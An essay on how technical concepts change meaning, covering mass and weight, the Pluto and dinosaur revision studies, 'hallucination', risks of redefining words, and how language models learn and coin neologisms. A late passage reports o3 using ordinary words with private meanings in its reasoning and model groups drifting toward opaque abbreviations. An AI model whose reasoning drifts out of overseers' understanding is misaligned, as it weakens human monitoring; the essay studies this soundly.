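Haket (2023), in *Nullius In Verba*, checked 1,500 uses of "mass" and "weight" in Royal Society papers from 1700 to 1920. Writers used "weight" to mean mass more often than to mean the force in every period except 1800 to 1825 and the first half of the eighteenth century. Every example in the sample from that half-century came from one admirer of Newton. When a writer meant either mass or weight in Newton's sense, the writer's identity, the scientific field and the object under discussion generally predicted the choice of word better than the meaning did. The chemist William Crookes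 announced that he would write "weight" for mass.

Haket concludes that Newton's reform was unsuccessful. This seems too harsh a judgment of "mass", because the word kept its technical meaning and no writer in the sample used it for the force. However, writers still used "weight" for both the force and the quantity of matter, and they most often used "mass" in its older sense of a lump of something.

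People probably kept confusing mass with weight because doing so rarely caused trouble. Gravity is almost the same everywhere on Earth, so a chemist who measured powders by weight would get the same proportions as one who measured them by mass. The distinction matters when calculating the motion of a planet. A definition of a model concept will probably hold best where mistakes have visible consequences, such as a failed prediction about what the model will do.

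### Do people change a concept after reading about it?

The astronomers' vote on Pluto let researchers test how people respond to a revised definition. *Conceptual Revision in Action* (Landes and Reuter, 2025) used two scientific findings that contradict what many people believe: Pluto is not a planet, and birds are dinosaurs. In such a test, though, people who have just read an explanation can guess which answer the researchers want.

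Landes and Reuter therefore hid the connection between the explanation and the test. They recruited 1,091 people online and had 730 of them read either a text of about 200 words or a longer explanation with pictures. Between 1.5 and 73 hours later, usually on the same day, these readers could take an apparently unrelated survey from a different account. Filler questions on topics such as chairs and Taylor Swift disguised its purpose. The final analysis included 548 of the readers and a control group of 361 people who had read nothing.

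Each person did one of three tasks. They said which of several items were planets or dinosaurs, completed a sentence such as "Pluto is …", or listed three features that came to mind. The table shows whether the readers gave fewer outdated answers than the control group.

| Task | "Planet" | "Dinosaur" |
|---|---|---|
| Sort items into categories | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Complete a sentence | Yes (*p* = 0.003) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.089) |
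| List three features | Yes (*p* = 0.005) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.38) |

A few minutes of reading changed how people sorted things, but dinosaurs still brought "extinct" to mind. In the two open-ended tasks, outdated answers about Pluto fell by around 20 percentage points.

In a follow-up with 180 other people, 49% already agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. So some readers of the Pluto explanation may have been completing a change that began years earlier. People also thought Pluto was much more like a typical planet than eagles are like a typical dinosaur.

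The hidden test makes these results more convincing than answers given straight after a lesson. But nearly a quarter of the readers did not return for the survey, while the control group had only one session and so could not lose people between sessions. If more attentive readers were more likely to return, the measured effects may be too large. A change that lasts a day may also disappear within a year. Someone who learns to sort a seagull with the dinosaurs may have kept the everyday concept and learned only a fact about birds, or a second, technical sense of "dinosaur". Landes and Reuter compare this to "fruit", which includes tomatoes for botanists but not for most cooks.

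A coined term has no old associations to replace, so its first users can learn the new ones directly. They will learn them mostly from the examples they happen to see. If early articles about "brell" all describe angry reviews, readers may come to think of anger whenever they see the word, even if they can repeat a definition that doesn't mention it.

### How "hallucination" changed

"Hallucination" had several technical meanings before most people heard it used about AI. In 2000, the computer-vision researchers Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade wrote of "hallucinating" faces, meaning deliberately adding plausible detail to a blurred picture. By 2018, machine-translation researchers were using the word for a fault in which a translation was fluent but had little to do with the original sentence. Researchers in automatic summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document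 didn't support.

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists and users began to call almost any confident falsehood from a chatbot a hallucination. In 2023, the Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year and added a sense for AI systems that produce false information. The public sense overlaps with the one from research on summaries, but the two differ in both directions:

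| What a chatbot does when it summarises a document | Research sense: unsupported by the document | Public sense: false |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a false date that the document does not contain | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Adds a correct date that the document does not contain | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Accurately repeats the document's own false date | Not a hallucination | Often a hallucination |

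The word still suggests that something is unreal, but the test for applying it changed from comparison with a document to comparison with the facts. The public needed a name for a problem, and this vivid word was available. The change was reasonable because most people who ask a chatbot a question give it no document, so the older test would have been no use to them.

Critics of the word "hallucination" have proposed replacements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers "confabulation", a medical term for false memories that people produce without meaning to deceive. The US standards agency NIST also chose "confabulation" for its 2024 guidance on generative AI, and mentioned "hallucinations" as a colloquial name. That same year, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued for "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern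 for whether it is true.

"Hallucination" suggests that the system perceives something that isn't there, and "confabulation" suggests that it fills a gap in memory. "Bullshit" covers a wider set of outputs, because if a chatbot has no concern for truth, its correct answers are bullshit too. The word is useful for criticizing the technology, but it is a poor name for a type of error because it doesn't separate the answers a user should trust from those she shouldn't.

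"Hallucination" is still the usual word in 2026 among both researchers and the public. Sastre and Rosá used it in their work on trained embeddings. Researchers who need more precision add a qualifier, often calling an error "intrinsic" if the output contradicts its source and "extrinsic" if the source can't confirm it. Readers comparing two published hallucination rates have to check which test produced each one.

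Chris Olah and other interpretability researchers use "polysemantic" for a unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The public has had no reason to borrow the word, because people can use a chatbot for years without needing to discuss its individual units. The word also looks technical, so few people will think they already understand it.

"Polysemantic" has not changed in the way "hallucination" did because it has stayed among specialists, but it is still unclear exactly which units it applies to. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several features, so the label depends on what counts as one feature. A unit that responds to wheels and headlights is polysemantic if these are separate features, but not if "parts of a car" is a single feature. Different sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations differently, so researchers can agree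 on the definition and still disagree about a particular unit.

### When a new use of a word backfires

Someone who tries to reform a word can end up worse off than if she had left it alone. Gibbons's *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention* describes several ways this can happen in politics.

People may misunderstand a term because they already use it differently. Gibbons imagines Sam, who favours free markets and constitutional democracy and calls her position "neoliberalism" because her ideas come from neoliberal scholars. Other people use the word for views she rejects, so they attribute those views to her and repeat the mistake to their friends. She would have communicated better by describing her views in ordinary words.

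People may also understand a term and misuse it on purpose. "Disinformation" is useful because it separates deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes, which need different remedies. But a politician can use the word to discredit an opponent who made an honest mistake. As more people do this, listeners stop believing the accusation even when it is accurate, and the distinction becomes harder to draw.

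The third danger is that the reformer may lose credibility. If she applies "trauma" or "violence" to events that most people consider mild, listeners may think she is exaggerating and dismiss her later claims, including those that fit the word's ordinary meaning. Koslow considers gradually broadening a word more feasible than suddenly redefining it, but Gibbons notes that even gradual broadening carries this risk.

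All these dangers could affect words for AI. A company might advertise a chatbot that "never hallucinates" because its answers always match the documents it retrieves. The claim could be true in the sense used in research on summaries, even if the documents were full of errors, but customers would take it to mean that the answers were correct. Once they discovered the difference, they might also distrust companies that had measured accuracy honestly.

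Gibbons thinks the riskiest approach is to give an existing word a new meaning that competes with its old one. Chalmers had pointed out that a new concept can benefit from an old word's prestige, but Gibbons replies that many political words have bad reputations. A coined term avoids most of this competition, but people can still exploit it as an insult or an advertisement, as they can any useful label. Declaring a word neutral may not help either. *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical* describes experiments by Napolitano and Reuter in which ordinary speakers treated "conspiracy theory" as a negative judgment, although many philosophers insist that it is purely descriptive.

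Gibbons did not measure how often attempts at reform backfire, and the danger may be smaller than the political examples suggest for a technical term that nobody gains votes by distorting. It is still sensible advice that a coiner should sometimes choose a less elegant proposal that people are less likely to misuse, and should start with a small audience that shares her aims.

### Can a definition resist disruption?

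New technology can also make a good definition inadequate without anyone misusing the word. Lundgren (2024) argues in *Undisruptable or stable concepts* that people can design concepts that avoid this. The main example is the "Appropriate Access" definition of information security from Lundgren and Möller's *Defining Information Security* (2017).

A common approach defines secure information by a list of properties, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability, but a new technology may create a threat that the list doesn't cover. *Conceptualising conceptual resilience* (Marchiori and Sta. Maria, 2026) describes the alternative, which defines secure information by what the people with a stake in it need. This definition stays the same even when those needs, or the methods of meeting them, change.

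The abstract definition seems harder to refute with a counterexample, partly because it depends on what counts as "appropriate", which is the difficult question. Its wording has remained stable, but it settles fewer cases by itself. For example, a hospital and a patient who disagree about who should see a medical record can both accept the definition without resolving their disagreement.

Marchiori and Sta. Maria prefer the term *resilience*, which they define as a concept's ability to continue to serve its purpose under pressure. They reply to Lundgren that resilience comes in degrees and that a concept may survive by adapting. For example, lawyers added "strict liability" for cases where intent or negligence can't be proved or doesn't need to be. The original concept of liability was still used to allocate responsibility, but in a narrower range of cases.

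They also distinguish a concept that has withstood a challenge from one that has never faced any. Survival is evidence of a concept's strength only if the concept has been challenged. "Polysemantic" has barely been tested, since the public has never adopted it.

Lundgren's strategy suggests improving "Gemma-favoured" by leaving a space in the definition for the model's name. An answer would then be "self-favoured" for model *M* if *M* rated it higher than most of its other answers to the same question. Researchers could keep this definition when Google replaced Gemma. Different answers would meet it for each model, just as different people are "the president" at different times.

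"Self-favoured" has the same drawback as "appropriate". An answer can be self-favoured for two models even if the models reward different qualities. If researchers found a quality that both models rewarded, such as agreeing with the user, they would need another word for it, with a definition that described the quality itself. A general definition can make a term last longer, but researchers still have to discover what the coiner hoped to name.

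### How language models handle new words

AI systems will also use the terms coined for AI, and they learn most of their vocabulary from text written before a certain date. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* cites a 2024 finding by Zheng, Ritter and Xu that replacing one word in a sentence with a new word of nearly the same meaning reduced machine-translation performance by almost half on average.

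Since then, researchers have built larger tests in several languages. The most detailed is *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which covers 4,271 dated Korean neologisms and 21 models, some with training data as recent as 2026. It tests how well models define, use and coin words, but not how well they translate them, so it doesn't show whether the loss that Zheng and co-workers found has disappeared.

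The table gives average scores for words that appeared before each model's training data ended and for words that appeared after. Thirteen of the models are available only through their companies' services, and anyone can download the other eight.

| Task | Company models, older words | Company models, newer words | Downloadable models, older words | Downloadable models, newer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
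| Define the word on its own | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it after seeing one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose the right word for a gap from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

A single sentence of context helped a great deal, but the company models still failed to define about two-thirds of the newer words. They did much better at choosing a word to fill a gap, partly because the context could rule out wrong options. A model may therefore use a coined term plausibly without being able to define it, as people often do.

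Five models that Kim and colleagues followed over time could define only 13% to 30% of the new words from the last year covered by their training data. Someone who coins a term therefore can't assume that a new model has learned it just because a few papers used it before the training data ended.

Correct information also improved models' answers less for older words. When Kim and colleagues asked how a word had been formed, adding its definition raised the company models' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for newer words but by only 3.3 for older ones. The test covered word structure, not meaning, but it gives some reason to expect that a model will be more likely to follow an explanation of "tovic" than a new definition of "honest".

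### The words that models invent

KoAGE also tests whether models coin words as people do. Kim and colleagues took real neologisms that one model couldn't define and gave the model their parts. In 82% of cases, it combined the parts by the same method as the human coiners, such as joining two whole words, but it seldom produced exactly the same word.

Groups of models behaved differently in simulations where four copies of one model played members of an online community and discussed a situation for which people had once coined a word. After twelve episodes, the researchers asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a name if at least two copies gave the same one. They did not ask the models to coin anything, but the full version of the test reminded them how Korean words can be formed.

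These groups matched the human method in only 48% of cases. They formed 32% of their names by abbreviation, compared with 16% for the people who coined words for the same situations and 12% for single models. Korean has many such abbreviations. "Gapbunssa", which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three words.

One possible explanation is that frequent users of a phrase shorten it to save effort, as people do. The instructions also had an effect, since the share of abbreviations rose to 44% when the reminder mentioned only shortening. Without the reminder or a detailed social setting, the groups coined a shared word in only 8% to 24% of sessions. The simulations covered 25 situations, and all the members of a group were copies of the same model, so they are weak evidence of what different AI systems would do over months of real work.

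Still, a drift towards abbreviation would make it harder for people to follow what models are discussing, because an abbreviation removes the parts from which an outsider could work out the meaning. Without context, the company models themselves could define only 27% of colloquial neologisms, compared with 37% of words from institutions. About half of the colloquial neologisms were blends or abbreviations, while the institutional words mostly consisted of whole nouns.

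Models can also use familiar words in unfamiliar ways, which is harder to notice. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model often used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its reasoning in ways that did not fit their ordinary meanings. A reader might take such a word literally, or guess at a private meaning when the model was only repeating a habit from training. One could test a guess by replacing the word with a paraphrase, a method called plug-in evaluation. Even a successful paraphrase might work only for that model, just as a trained embedding works only for the model it was trained for.

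### What would keep a term fixed?

The next model will learn a term mainly from how people have used it in writing. If the public meaning shifts, as it did for "hallucination", the training data will reflect the shift, and the model will probably use the word as most people do. A company could train the model to use the original meaning, but the model would then use the word differently from most of its users.

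A term that people and successive models share needs a fixed standard for checking whether its use has changed. The examples written for the term's public entry, with their original answers, could provide one if the editor left some unpublished so that models couldn't memorise them. At regular intervals, someone could ask different groups to apply the term to the unpublished examples without showing them the definition. A group's drift is then the share of examples on which its answers differ from the original ones.

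Suppose after three years the drift is 3% for researchers, 12% for a new model and 30% for journalists. The researchers could still use the term in papers without explaining it. They should give the new model the definition and several examples whenever they use the term with it. When writing for the public, they would do better to describe the pattern in ordinary words, or accept the new meaning and choose another term for the old one.

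The test depends on a correct answer key. If later work shows that the original examples mixed two patterns, the editor should revise the set and record the change in the entry. She also needs a way to reach the people who use the term, because recording how far their usage has drifted will not reverse the drift.
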